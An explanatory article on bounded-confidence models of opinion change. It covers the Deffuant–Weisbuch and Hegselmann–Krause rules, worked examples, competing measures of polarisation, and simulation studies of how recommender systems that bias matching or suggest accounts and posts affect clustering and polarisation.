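# Bounded-confidence models of opinion change on social media, and what they can show about recommender systems

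## How bounded-confidence models work

Bounded-confidence models are computer simulations of how opinions change in a population. Each simulated person, or agent, holds an opinion represented by a number, usually between 0 and 1, and agents who interact move towards each other's opinions. The models are called "bounded-confidence" because an agent responds only to opinions within a set distance of its own. Two groups of researchers, one in France and one in Germany, developed the standard versions independently around 2000. Since about 2019, other researchers have added recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks the posts, accounts or videos a user sees, to study whether personalised feeds divide people.

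Bounded-confidence models belong to a field called opinion dynamics. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (Borile, Lenti and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding the fewest assumptions about individuals that will produce a collective pattern such as consensus. Most of the work uses agent-based models: the modeller writes a rule for individuals, gives the population some starting opinions, applies the rule thousands or millions of times and looks at the resulting opinions. An opinion can stand for a place on the left–right spectrum, a preferred tax rate or a guess about next year's prices. It has to be something with a halfway point, because the agents mostly compromise.

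### Why averaging models had a problem

The older models work by repeated averaging. The American statistician Morris DeGroot gave the best-known version in 1974. In every round each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everybody's opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j. The weights are non-negative, stay the same from round to round, and add up to 1 for each agent. If aᵢⱼ is zero, agent i ignores agent j, so the non-zero weights form a social network.

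Such a population almost always ends in complete agreement. This happens if every agent gives some weight to its own opinion and a chain of influence runs from each agent to every other. Without the weight on their own opinions, two agents who each adopt the other's view would swap opinions forever. Suppose three agents start at 0, 0.5 and 1, where the outer two each average with the middle one and the middle one averages all three. After one round they are at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the gap between the outer two keeps halving every round. Starting further apart or weakening the links delays agreement but doesn't prevent it.

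A broad class of models of opinion change led to universal agreement, but real disagreements last. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume in order to generate the bimodal outcome" that studies of divided communities kept finding. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen offered one answer, a model in which agents always keep some attachment to their initial opinions. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) repeats an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Plain averaging with the same weights would have brought all four to the same opinion.

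Bounded confidence is a different and simpler answer, since it doesn't assume that agents have any lasting attachment to their first opinions. Each agent gives weight only to agents whose opinions are close to its own, and it updates those weights as opinions change. The network of influence therefore changes while the model runs, and it can split into disconnected groups.

### The two rules

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (2000), published the version now known as the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. It came out of a project on European farm policy, where the practical question was how farmers come to adopt environmentally friendly methods. At each step the program picks two agents, i and j, at random and compares their opinions. If the gap |xᵢ − xⱼ| is larger than the confidence bound ε, nothing happens. If the gap is within ε, both agents move:

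xᵢ becomes xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ)
xⱼ becomes xⱼ + μ(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Both lines use the agents' opinions from before the meeting. The convergence rate μ, a number from 0 to 0.5, sets the share of the gap that each agent closes. At μ = 0.5 the two meet in the middle, and at μ = 0.1 each closes a tenth of the gap. Some modellers have allowed values above 0.5, but Li, Luo and Porter (2023) point out in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds* that the agents then overshoot the midpoint and change sides.

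Deffuant and colleagues justified the bound by saying that people whose views differ too much do not bother to discuss them. This is an assumption about psychology and needs its own evidence.

In the Hegselmann–Krause model everybody moves at once. Each agent finds all the agents whose opinions lie within ε of its own, counts itself among them, and adopts their plain average:

xᵢ(t+1) = the mean of all xⱼ(t) for which |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

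The simultaneous-updating model has no μ, and it involves no randomness once the modeller has fixed the starting opinions. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues suggest in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* that simultaneous updating suits a panel of experts who meet repeatedly. Their own pairwise rule is closer to a series of chance conversations.

The papers differ on whether a gap of exactly ε counts as inside the bound. The difference rarely matters, because randomly drawn opinions almost never fall exactly ε apart.

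### Three agents, two outcomes

In an example with ε = 0.35 and μ = 0.5, agents A, B and C hold opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A and B can influence each other because their opinions are 0.3 apart, and so can B and C. A and C cannot, because their opinions are 0.6 apart.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rule, A and B meet first | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rule, B and C meet first | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
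| Simultaneous rule, after round 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Simultaneous rule, after round 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the pairwise rule, the first meeting that changes any opinions determines how the group splits. If that meeting is between A and B, both move to 0.35, and C, at 0.8, is then 0.45 away from each of them, too far for any further influence. If it is between B and C, both move to 0.65, and A is too far away instead. A meeting between A and C changes nothing. The group therefore always splits, and chance decides whether B ends up on the low side or the high side.

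Under the simultaneous rule, B averages all three opinions and stays at 0.5. A averages 0.2 and 0.5 and moves to 0.35, while C averages 0.5 and 0.8 and moves to 0.65. A and C are now 0.3 apart, within the bound for the first time, so in the second round all three average the same three opinions and agree on 0.5.

Whether the three agents split also depends on μ. After a first meeting with A, B stands at 0.5 − 0.3μ, and its distance to C is 0.3 + 0.3μ. That distance stays within 0.35 only if μ is at most one sixth. If μ is that small, B can still interact with C, and the three may come together if B's meetings alternate between its neighbours, or may split if B meets the same one several times in a row. In large populations μ matters much less. Deffuant and colleagues found that it mainly changes how long the process takes and how much the final positions vary between runs.

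### How many clusters survive

Suppose a thousand agents start with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each has close neighbours, and a chain of small steps connects any two agents, however different their views. Weisbuch and colleagues point out that separate clusters are therefore a surprising result, even though real disagreements often persist. Compromise might be expected to spread along the chain until everyone agreed, as it does in DeGroot's model.

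The chain breaks because agents at either end of the opinion range have neighbours on one side only. They move inward, and opinions cluster a little way in from each end. These clusters are denser than the stretch between them, so they draw agents out of the middle. This happens, for example, under the simultaneous rule with six agents in a row, each exactly ε from the next. The middle two stay within ε of each other for four rounds. By then the outer agents have moved in far enough that each middle agent has two others from its own side within ε and only one from the other side. The fifth round therefore pulls the middle two more than ε apart, leaving two camps of three.

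In the pairwise model, the number of large clusters can be estimated as 1/(2ε), rounded down. Each cluster draws in the opinions within ε on either side of it, so neighbouring clusters end up about 2ε apart, and the outermost ones sit about ε from the ends of the scale. With n clusters, these distances add up to ε + 2ε(n − 1) + ε = 2εn, which has to fit into a scale of length 1. The estimate is one cluster for a bound of 0.3, two for 0.2, and five for 0.1.

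Deffuant and colleagues checked the estimate on 250 random starts for each value of ε and found good agreement, but it is still rough. Ben-Naim, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Bifurcations and Patterns in Compromise Processes*, solved the equations for an unlimited population with μ = 0.5. They found that the single central cluster splits in two at ε ≈ 0.27, compared with 0.25 in the estimate, and that large clusters end up closer to 2.155ε apart than 2ε. They also found tiny clusters between the large ones, each with roughly a ten-thousandth as many agents as its large neighbours. The estimate leaves these out, and a simulation with a thousand agents will mostly miss them. When ε is close to the value where the central cluster splits, the same settings give one cluster in some runs and two in others.

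The estimate also applies only to the pairwise model. Hegselmann and Krause ran their model with 625 random opinions and got 38 surviving opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25, so it shows the same broad pattern of fewer clusters as ε grows. But Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, puts the consensus threshold for simultaneous averaging at about ε = 0.19, where the pairwise estimate would give two clusters. Below their consensus thresholds, both models behave less regularly than any simple formula suggests.

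### Why nobody becomes more extreme

Whatever the value of ε, pairwise compromise cannot move an opinion outside the population's initial range. Agent i's new opinion, xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ), equals (1 − μ)xᵢ + μxⱼ, a weighted average of two existing opinions, so it lies between them. The range of opinions can therefore shrink but never widen.

The sum of the distances between all pairs of agents also never increases, which is a stronger statement. When agents i and j meet at a distance d and both move, the distance between them shrinks to (1 − 2μ)d. The other distances that change are those from i and j to each third agent k, which lies either between i and j or to one side of both.

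- If k lies outside the stretch between i and j, one of the two moves towards k and the other moves away by the same amount. The two distances to k add up to what they did before.
- If k lies between i and j, the two distances to k added up to exactly d before the meeting. Both agents then moved towards their midpoint, and k is at most d/2 from that midpoint, so the new distances add up to d at most.

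Every successful meeting between agents who differ thus cuts the total by at least 2μd. In the three-agent example, the total falls from 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.2 to 0.9 after the first meeting. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) gave this proof for μ = 0.5 in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*. Gómez-Serrano, Graham and Le Boudec (2010) proved the general result in *The Bounded Confidence Model Of Opinion Dynamics*, showing that for any μ strictly between 0 and 1 the mean opinion stays fixed and the standard deviation never grows. They also proved that a group of agents linked by a chain of close opinions can break up but can never join another group, because agents separated by a gap wider than ε cannot influence each other.

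The argument holds however i and j meet, whether at random, on a network or because software arranged it, provided that agents only move towards each other.

Simultaneous averaging gives a weaker guarantee. Opinions still stay within their starting range, but their mean can shift and the sum of pairwise distances can increase. For example, consider a population with four agents at 0, one at 0.15, one at 0.3 and forty at 1, with ε = 0.2. After one update, the four agents at 0 rise to 0.03, while the agent at 0.15 falls to 0.075 and the one at 0.3 falls to 0.225. The falls total 0.15 and the rises total 0.12, so these six agents are on average farther from the forty, and the sum of all pairwise distances goes from 223.95 to 224.31. The increase is slight and requires a lopsided population.

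The basic model can therefore keep opinions from merging and pull a moderate towards one side, as it did with B, but it cannot produce an opinion more extreme than the most extreme one it began with. To get more extreme opinions, a modeller has to add something, such as repulsion, where agents move away from opinions they dislike, or a source of extreme content outside the population.

### What counts as polarisation

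The word "polarised", which readers may well use for the end of the three-agent example, could refer to either fragmentation or issue polarisation. Consensus means that one cluster remains, and fragmentation means that several do. Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question are far apart, and it can fall while a population becomes fragmented.

Sîrbu and colleagues measure polarisation as the average opinion distance between pairs of agents. In our example, that average drops from 0.4 to 0.3 for A, B and C while one connected group becomes two. They measure fragmentation by an effective number of clusters, C = (Σcᵢ)²/Σcᵢ², where cᵢ is the number of agents in cluster i. Two equal clusters give 2, and our clusters of two agents and one give 9/5, or 1.8. In a large population with opinions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average distance starts at one third and falls to about one quarter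 when two equal camps form at 0.25 and 0.75.

When a later study built on the pairwise rule reports that a recommender raised polarisation by this measure, it means that polarisation ended higher than in a run without the recommender. In both runs, the agents ended closer together, on average, than they began.

A claim that a model "produces polarisation" means little without a stated measure, because different measures can give different results. In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of the word that researchers tend to run together, including the gap between the two most extreme people, the overall scatter of opinions, the number of separate groups, the distance between the groups' average positions, and how closely the members of each group agree with one another. They show that, for any two of the nine, a population can become more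 polarised in one sense while staying the same or becoming less polarised in the other. In the three-agent example, the gap between the extremes shrinks from 0.6 to 0.45, but the number of groups rises and agreement within the groups becomes perfect.

All nine senses of polarisation concern people's opinions. Affective polarisation is dislike of the other political side, however near or far its opinions are. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), in a review of research on the United States, traces how scholars moved from treating polarisation as a matter of policy positions to treating it as a matter of emotion. *Mass Polarization Across Time and Space*, a book-length study, estimates ideological and affective polarisation separately, across 92 countries and 49 years. A basic bounded-confidence model has only one number per agent, its opinion, so nothing in the model represents hostility. Even if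 the confidence bound is read as a kind of intolerance, it has the same value for every agent throughout the run, so the model cannot show dislike growing.

### Where a recommender comes in

A recommender system uses what a user has liked, watched or followed before to predict which available items they are most likely to engage with, and puts those first. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, explain that this is hard to study one part at a time because the feed affects users' opinions, their opinions affect what they click on, and their clicks determine the next feed. Researchers call this a closed loop.

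The Deffuant–Weisbuch model pairs people at random, but on a platform, software such as a recommender system makes many of those pairings. A 2018 review of physicists' models, *Reality Inspired Voter Models*, had already described the separate clusters as parties that each live in their own "echo chamber". Sîrbu and colleagues replaced the random draw with one that favours pairs who already agree, reasoning that platforms want to maximise use and that people tend to like what matches their views. They acknowledged that the link between such selection and a divided public was unproven and that earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions.

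## The case for simple models of recommenders as biased matching

Sîrbu and colleagues changed only how the Deffuant–Weisbuch model picks pairs of agents. Their recommender has no posts, clicks or viewing histories, and it corresponds to no actual platform. Researchers who defend this kind of work don't regard that as a defect, because they use simple models to test whether a given mechanism is enough to produce a given outcome. If agents who follow the stated rules end up divided, those rules are enough to produce division without further assumptions, such as hostility between the groups. Whether the mechanism operates on a real platform, and how much it matters there, are separate questions.

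### What an abstract model is for

This defence is older than the worry about personalised feeds. *When the centre becomes radical*, a German newspaper article by the journalist Gero von Randow (2003), described a simulation by Deffuant, Weisbuch and two co-workers. Each agent had one number for its opinion and another for its uncertainty, and confident agents moved uncertain ones more than the reverse. When the moderates were uncertain enough, a few extremists could draw nearly everyone to one end of the scale. The sociologist Petra Ahrweiler objected that the model reduced a disagreement to a single number, although computers could by then handle agents with knowledge, needs and interests.

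Deffuant, Weisbuch and colleagues (2003) replied in *Simple is beautiful … and necessary* that making a model complicated doesn't make it realistic. Agents with "beliefs, desires and intentions", a popular design at the time, rest on common-sense notions with little science behind them. The social sciences have competing schools and no agreed rules for a modeller to borrow. They thought the hard part was to establish how a model behaves and to connect that behaviour with evidence.

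They had a practical reason to think so. Their opinion model began as one part of a much larger simulation of farmers, which also covered economic calculation and the spread of information and drew partly on interviews. The larger model had too many parameters to study systematically. Even with millions of runs, the researchers could hardly have interpreted the results without knowing how the opinion part behaved alone. On this argument, simplified models supply "stylised facts", or general patterns without the detail, that help researchers understand the complicated ones. Deffuant's lecture slides, *Agent based models of social dynamics. What for?*, later put the farm project under the heading "temptation of realism".

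In the 2003 reply, the modellers also separate what they found from what they had put in. They had more or less written into the rules that extremists do better when moderates are uncertain. They had not expected near-unanimity at one extreme, even when the two extremes started out equally strong. But the extremist movements they had in mind, such as the Bolsheviks and the Nazis, never won near-unanimity. They suggested that the model might suit fashion better, or French attitudes to divorce and abortion, where a once extreme position has become almost universal. If this were a habit, I would call it the weak spot of the approach, because a model is very hard to refute if its makers can move it to a new subject whenever the result doesn't fit the old one. To their credit, the modellers advised caution about applying it to concrete political situations.

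Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, calls his model "extremely simple" and expects it to suggest possible explanations and new questions for empirical research. Hegselmann and Krause (2009), in *Deliberative exchange, truth, and cognitive division of labour*, described their approach as "low-resolution" because it leaves out most of the detail of how people exchange views. Bramson and colleagues compare such models to the physicist's frictionless plane. They ask whether a model captures a plausible mechanism even roughly, and leave aside whether it portrays real opinions.

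Deffuant, Moss and Jager (2006), in *Dialogues Concerning a (Possibly) New Science*, present the argument over simple models as a conversation. Experimentalist, who wants models built on experimental findings, brings up the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and form elaborate patterns. Experimentalist argues that the game links individual rules to collective results, but that we learn nothing about society from it. Dreamer, who wants abstract principles, replies that physics depends on the principle of inertia even though nobody can observe it directly.

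An experimentalist could fairly object that a modeller who may pick any rule can easily find one sufficient to produce a given outcome. Such a result is useful only when there is independent reason to believe the rule. The reason to believe in biased matching is that platforms gain from showing people what they will like. Deffuant and colleagues justified the confidence bound by appealing to common sense.

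### How the biased match works

The program picks an agent i at random, as before. It then picks the partner j with a probability that depends on the distance dᵢⱼ between their opinions:

pᵢ(j) = dᵢⱼ^(−γ) / Σₖ dᵢₖ^(−γ)

The sum runs over every agent k other than i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The matching bias γ sets how steeply the chance of a meeting falls with distance. Suppose agent i has three possible partners, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With γ = 2 their weights are 100, 25 and 6.25, which total 131.25, so the nearest partner is chosen with probability 100/131.25, or about 76 per cent.

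| Matching bias | Partner at 0.1 | Partner at 0.2 | Partner at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| γ = 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| γ = 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

Only the ratios of the distances matter, so a partner twice as far away is 2^γ times less likely to be chosen. No partner is ever ruled out. Identical opinions would cause a division by zero, so Sîrbu and colleagues treat any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001.

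The bias at γ = 1 looks mild with three partners, but it is strong in a large population. If 500 agents have opinions spaced evenly from 0 to 1, random matching gives an agent in the middle a tenth of its partners from within 0.05 of its own opinion. That share rises to about 63 per cent at γ = 1 and about 92 per cent at γ = 1.6.

The confidence bound still applies after the match. The bias determines who meets, and ε determines whether the meeting has any effect.

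Favouring meetings between similar agents can divide a group, even though every effective meeting brings two agents closer together. For example, with ε = 0.35 and μ = 0.5, agents A, B and C might start at 0.25, 0.40 and 0.70. A and C are too far apart to influence each other. If A and B meet first, both move to 0.325, which leaves C 0.375 away and permanently out of reach. If B and C meet first, both move to 0.55, A is only 0.30 away, and all three will eventually agree. Under random matching the two outcomes are equally likely. The group splits about 60 per cent of the time at γ = 1 and about 66 per cent at γ = 2, because the recommender makes A and B more likely to meet before B and C do.

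### What the simulations found

Sîrbu and colleagues ran the model with 500 agents, any two of whom could meet. Starting opinions were drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They fixed μ at 0.5, varied ε and γ over a grid, and averaged 100 runs for each combination. A round was 500 meetings, and a run ended once no opinion had moved by more than 0.00001 in any round for at least 1,000 rounds. The values of μ, ε and γ did not come from data.

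| Confidence bound | Random matching | Biased matching |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | Two clusters | Moves towards three as γ rises |
| ε = 0.32 | One cluster | Splitting starts before γ = 1; close to two clusters on average at γ = 1.6 |
| ε = 0.35 | One cluster | Splitting starts at about γ = 1.3 |
| ε above 0.4 | One cluster | One cluster |

The bias therefore raises the confidence bound that a population needs for consensus. Close to the boundary, the outcome depends on chance. At ε = 0.32 and γ = 1.1, two clusters coexisted for a while and then merged in one run, but in others they never merged.

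The recommender breaks a consensus only in a fairly narrow range of ε, from a little under 0.3, where random matching starts to give one cluster reliably, to about 0.4. Below that range, it may add a cluster to a population that would have split anyway. Above it, the recommender may only slow agreement down. Nobody had measured ε for a real population here, so we can't tell from this result whether any country or platform falls within the range.

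The upper limit of 0.4 also depends on opinions being evenly spread at the start. When Sîrbu and colleagues started the population with a gap in opinions around 0.5, the confidence bound needed for consensus rose even under random matching. Adding the recommender raised it further, towards ε = 1. Opinions in real populations often start out unevenly spread, so this result is probably the more relevant of the two, and it makes the recommender look more harmful.

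In simulations with 100 to 1,000 agents, smaller populations split more readily and varied more from run to run. On a network in which a few agents have very many links, the results barely changed when each new agent joined with five links, but the number of clusters grew when each joined with one.

Their other main finding is that at ε = 0.4, where everyone agrees in the end, the number of meetings needed to reach agreement grows roughly like exp(γ^3.4). The growth is much the same if one counts only the meetings that change an opinion, so meetings with no effect don't explain it. Agreement takes longer because each compromise removes an amount of disagreement proportional to the gap between the two agents, and the recommender keeps pairing agents whose opinions are already close.

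Sîrbu and colleagues' formula implies that a strong bias greatly delays consensus but a weak one hardly matters. Compared with random matching, the process takes about a tenth longer at γ = 0.5, about 2.7 times as long at γ = 1, and about 53 times as long at γ = 1.5. The formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that even a weak bias hinders consensus in practice.

They also removed the confidence bound by setting ε = 1, so that any two agents could influence each other. The population always ended in one cluster, though with a strong bias many clusters coexisted for a long time first. In this model, biased matching alone delays agreement but never prevents it. The authors argue that a sufficiently late consensus is no consensus. That is fair, but unless someone specifies how many meetings make up a week, "late" could mean a month or a century.

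### Does the recommender polarise?

The paper's title says that algorithmic bias amplifies polarisation, which is measured by the mean distance between pairs of opinions. Suppose a population would reach agreement under random matching but splits into two equal clusters, at 0.25 and 0.75, under the recommender. The amplification is the increase in final mean distance from 0 to 1/4. But the evenly spread opinions at the start had a mean distance of 1/3, and no recommender in this model could have pushed the population above that, because pairwise compromise never increases the total distance across all pairs.

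More clusters don't change this. For n equal, evenly spaced clusters, the mean distance is (1 − 1/n²)/3, which is 1/4 for two clusters, about 0.30 for three, and approaches 1/3 as n grows. Once the agents have settled, the measure therefore depends mostly on the number of clusters. Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that it separates an even spread from a clustered population poorly, but they see no difficulty because their runs end in clusters. That is a good answer when comparing two end states, but it doesn't help when comparing the end of a run with its beginning.

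Other measures of polarisation give different results. Bramson and colleagues describe dispersion, which can be measured as the average distance from the mean opinion; coverage, by which a population is more polarised when more of the opinion scale is empty; and regionalisation, the number of empty stretches between occupied ones. The table applies these measures to the same example, with the scale divided into ten equal bins for coverage.

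| Measure | Even start | Random matching: one cluster | Recommender: two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dispersion | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coverage (share of bins empty) | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Regionalisation (empty stretches) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Measured by dispersion, the population ends up exactly as divided under the recommender as it was at the start. Measured by coverage, it ends up less polarised than it would have been under random matching, because coverage counts lost variety as polarisation. Regionalisation is the only one of the four measures on which the recommender leaves the population more polarised than it was at the start and more polarised than random matching would have left it.

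The remaining claim is that biased matching can preserve disagreement that random matching, an unrealistic baseline, would have worn away. Sîrbu and colleagues open their paper by describing polarisation as a worsening trend in Western societies. A model in which distances can only shrink cannot reproduce that trend, but it might help to explain why a divided public stays divided.

### Adding media outlets

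In *Mass Media Impact on Opinion Evolution in Biased Digital Environments*, Pansanella, Sîrbu and colleagues (2023) kept the matching formula and added newspapers and broadcasters as agents whose opinions never change. After each meeting between two ordinary agents, there is a fixed probability that one of them also meets an outlet. If the outlet's position lies within ε of the agent's opinion, the agent moves halfway towards it. The researchers averaged results over 100 runs with 100 agents each. Small populations split more easily in this family of models, so the reported cluster counts may be too high.

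One of Pansanella and colleagues' four scenarios has a single extremist outlet at 0. When ε is 0.5, the outlet eventually draws the whole population to its position, and the recommender does little to stop it. At lower values of ε, fewer agents end up at the extreme as γ rises, and an opposing cluster survives elsewhere on the scale. They call the algorithmic bias a "partial protector" against the extremist message.

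The recommender protects agents from propaganda by reducing contact between those the outlet has reached and those it hasn't. In the model, propaganda spreads second-hand, through agents who have partly accepted it and can still talk to the rest. The recommender doesn't hide the outlet, because there is only one and every agent is equally likely to encounter it.

The same mechanism explains why more frequent propaganda can win fewer converts. Suppose the outlet is at 0, ε = 0.3, and two agents are at 0.18 and 0.40. If the agents meet each other first, both move to 0.29, close enough for the outlet to win both over. If the agent at 0.18 meets the outlet first, it moves to 0.09. The agent at 0.40 is then 0.31 from the other agent and 0.40 from the outlet, too far for either to influence it. More frequent contact with the outlet makes the second sequence more likely. Pansanella and colleagues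 found that the extremist cluster was largest when contact with the outlet was rare or moderately frequent.

Hegselmann had reached a similar result under the simultaneous rule. He added a group of radicals, who all hold the opinion 0.9 and never move, to 50 ordinary agents. For some values of ε, a larger group of radicals converted fewer ordinary agents. He warned that he had used just one run for each setting, with evenly spaced starting opinions. Still, the effect appears in two models with different updating rules, and defenders of abstract models want this sort of evidence that a surprising consequence doesn't depend on one modeller's choices.

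A moderate outlet with an opinion of 0.5 helped less than hoped. It reduced fragmentation when agents met it rarely, but when they met it often, it quickly drew in everyone close enough to be influenced and left small groups near the extremes. A stronger recommender made those groups larger.

With two opposed outlets, at 0.05 and 0.95, polarisation can rise over time, which it could not do in the original model. The proof that distances never grow assumes that both parties to a meeting move, and an outlet doesn't. If ε is large, the population tends to divide into two camps close to the outlets' positions. Two equal camps exactly at those positions would have a mean pairwise distance of 0.45, well above the starting 1/3. The outlets cause the rise in polarisation, whereas a stronger recommender shrinks the two extreme camps and leaves more agents in between.

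Adding a third outlet at 0.5 often kept populations with ε of at least 0.4 from ever settling. An agent at 0.3, for instance, is within reach of both the moderate outlet and the one at 0.05, and moves back and forth between them. A strong matching bias reduced this movement by making encounters with the farther outlet rare.

The same formula that breaks up a consensus in the 2019 paper thus keeps an extremist from winning over part of the population in the 2023 one. Sîrbu and colleagues had anticipated something similar. They suggest in their discussion that if agents could also repel one another, matching similar people might make consensus easier, because they would avoid the encounters that drive them apart.

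## Models in which the recommender picks contacts or posts

The matching-bias recommender uses everybody's opinion directly to arrange conversations. Real platforms use records of whom people follow, what they click on and how long they watch to choose which accounts to suggest and which posts to show. Several groups have built opinion models that are closer to real platforms. These models need extra assumptions about clicking, watching and unfollowing, and their results still depend on the opinion rule, some of them entirely.

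### Suggesting accounts to follow

Facebook's "People You May Know" and Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggest accounts, so they change the network through which opinions spread. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, simulated such suggestions among 400 users joined by about 5,500 follow links. Three of their recommenders use only the follow links. One scores accounts by how much their connections overlap with the user's. Personalised PageRank follows links at random from the user, restarting now and then, and suggests the accounts it reaches most often. SALSA, a method Twitter used, builds on PageRank. A fourth recommender matches users by opinion, using the formula of Sîrbu and colleagues. A user who accepts a suggestion interacts with the new account and drops a randomly chosen old one, because attention is limited.

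Cinus and colleagues ran all their simulations under two opinion rules. The first is pairwise bounded confidence with ε and μ both at 0.2, except that only the follower's opinion moves. The second comes from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal and assumes that one side is right. An opinion is a degree of belief that, for example, a new drug works better than an old one. The new drug succeeds 50.5 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. Users who believe in the new drug try it 15 times and share the results, and their followers update by Bayes' rule. A follower with a belief of 0.5 who hears of nine successes moves to 0.515, and one who hears of six moves to 0.485. This rule has no confidence bound, but disagreement can last because doubters stop testing the new drug and so produce no evidence about it.

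The study measures the correlation between users' opinions and the average opinion of the accounts they follow, and scores how rarely someone following links at random would cross from one half of the opinion scale to the other. The table gives the change in each measure when Personalised PageRank is switched on, averaged over 500 runs. Homophily here is the chance that a user starts with their community's opinion instead of a random one.

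| Starting network | Correlation, bounded confidence | Correlation, drug trials | Separation, bounded confidence | Separation, drug trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophily 0.2, communities mixed | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Homophily 0.8, communities mixed | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Homophily 0.2, communities separate | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Homophily 0.8, communities separate | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

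On the first measure, the recommender matters when like-minded people already tend to follow each other (homophily above 0.5) but the communities still have many links between them. All the recommenders raised the correlation in such networks, under both opinion rules. Where the communities were already separate, the link-based recommenders did little or even mixed them. On the second measure, initial homophily wasn't necessary, since PageRank separated the two sides just as much at low homophily as at high. The overlap-based recommender mostly reduced separation slightly, probably because it looks only at a user's immediate surroundings.

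Cinus and colleagues take the agreement between the two opinion rules as a sign of robustness. The agreement gives some support to the direction of the effect, although the gain in correlation was four times as large under bounded confidence. But both measures depend on who follows whom, which the recommender changes directly, and neither captures how far apart opinions are, so the opinion rule may have little to do with these results. The comparison run has no recommendations and therefore no unfollowing, so its network never changes, and the measured effect includes whatever would result from changing links in any way.

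The unfollowing rule mattered much more than the opinion rule. In the high-homophily, mixed network, when users were more likely to drop accounts they disagreed with, correlation rose by 0.76 instead of 0.08 under bounded confidence, and by 0.42 instead of 0.02 under the drug-trial rule.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses a third opinion rule, the voter model, which leaves no room for compromise because everyone holds one of two opinions. A user sometimes copies a random neighbour's opinion and otherwise replaces one of their links with a link to somebody who shares their opinion. The new contact may be anyone in the network or, to imitate a platform's suggestions, only a friend of a friend. When users replaced links often, choosing from the whole network produced two large camps. Choosing only from friends of friends produced many small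 groups and isolated users, and made it less likely that one opinion would take over. In networks that began with tightly knit neighbourhoods, the most common group size was only about 8 per cent of the population.

The likely reason is that a friend of a friend is already connected to the user through a mutual friend, so linking the two can never rejoin separate pieces of the network, whereas freely chosen links can. Opinions in this model start out random, with no homophily, and the network still splits into pieces. That doesn't contradict Cinus and colleagues, because the linking rule builds in homophily from the start by joining only people who agree.

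### Suggesting accounts or suggesting posts

Platforms have moved from suggesting friends of friends towards selecting posts by their content. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) compares these two approaches in an extended Hegselmann–Krause model. Each of 500 users follows about 15 others and sees their latest posts along with ten recommended ones. The link-based recommender finds the accounts with the most neighbours in common with the user and shows their recent posts. The content-based recommender shows the posts whose opinions are closest to the user's own.

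- The user averages the posts within the confidence bound and moves a share α of the way towards that average.
- With probability q, the user unfollows someone whose post fell outside the bound and follows the author of a recommended post that fell inside it.
- The user publishes. With probability p this is a repost of something agreeable, and otherwise it is the user's own opinion.

Opinions run from −1 to 1 and the bound is 0.45, equivalent to 0.225 on a 0-to-1 scale. Suppose a user at 0.1 sees posts at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The post at 0.9 is out of range and the other two average 0.3, so with α = 0.05 the user moves 5% of the way from 0.1 to 0.3, to 0.11. The user may now unfollow the account that posted at 0.9.

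Either opinions or the network can therefore separate first. With q = 0.025 and random recommendations, Zhao and colleagues show a run at α = 0.05 in which opinions split into camps before the network did, and one at α = 0.005 in which the network separated first. They score each run by how segregated the network already was while polarisation was changing, where polarisation is how closely the distances between all pairs of opinions resemble those of a fully clustered population. When α and q were similar, content-based recommendation pushed runs towards separating the network first, while opinions more often diverged first under link-based recommendation. In some runs where α was much larger than q, content-based recommendation had the opposite effect.

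The rules suggest two reasons for the main result. Content-based posts are almost always within the bound, so a user who wants to replace a followed account has plenty of others with similar opinions to choose from. These posts also weaken the influence of other people's views. If six followed accounts within the bound are on average 0.2 away from the user's opinion, ten extra posts at the user's own opinion reduce the average distance to 0.075. This second effect may be the smaller one, since Zhao and colleagues calculate that in idealised networks the forces on opinions look nearly the same whichever recommender is used.

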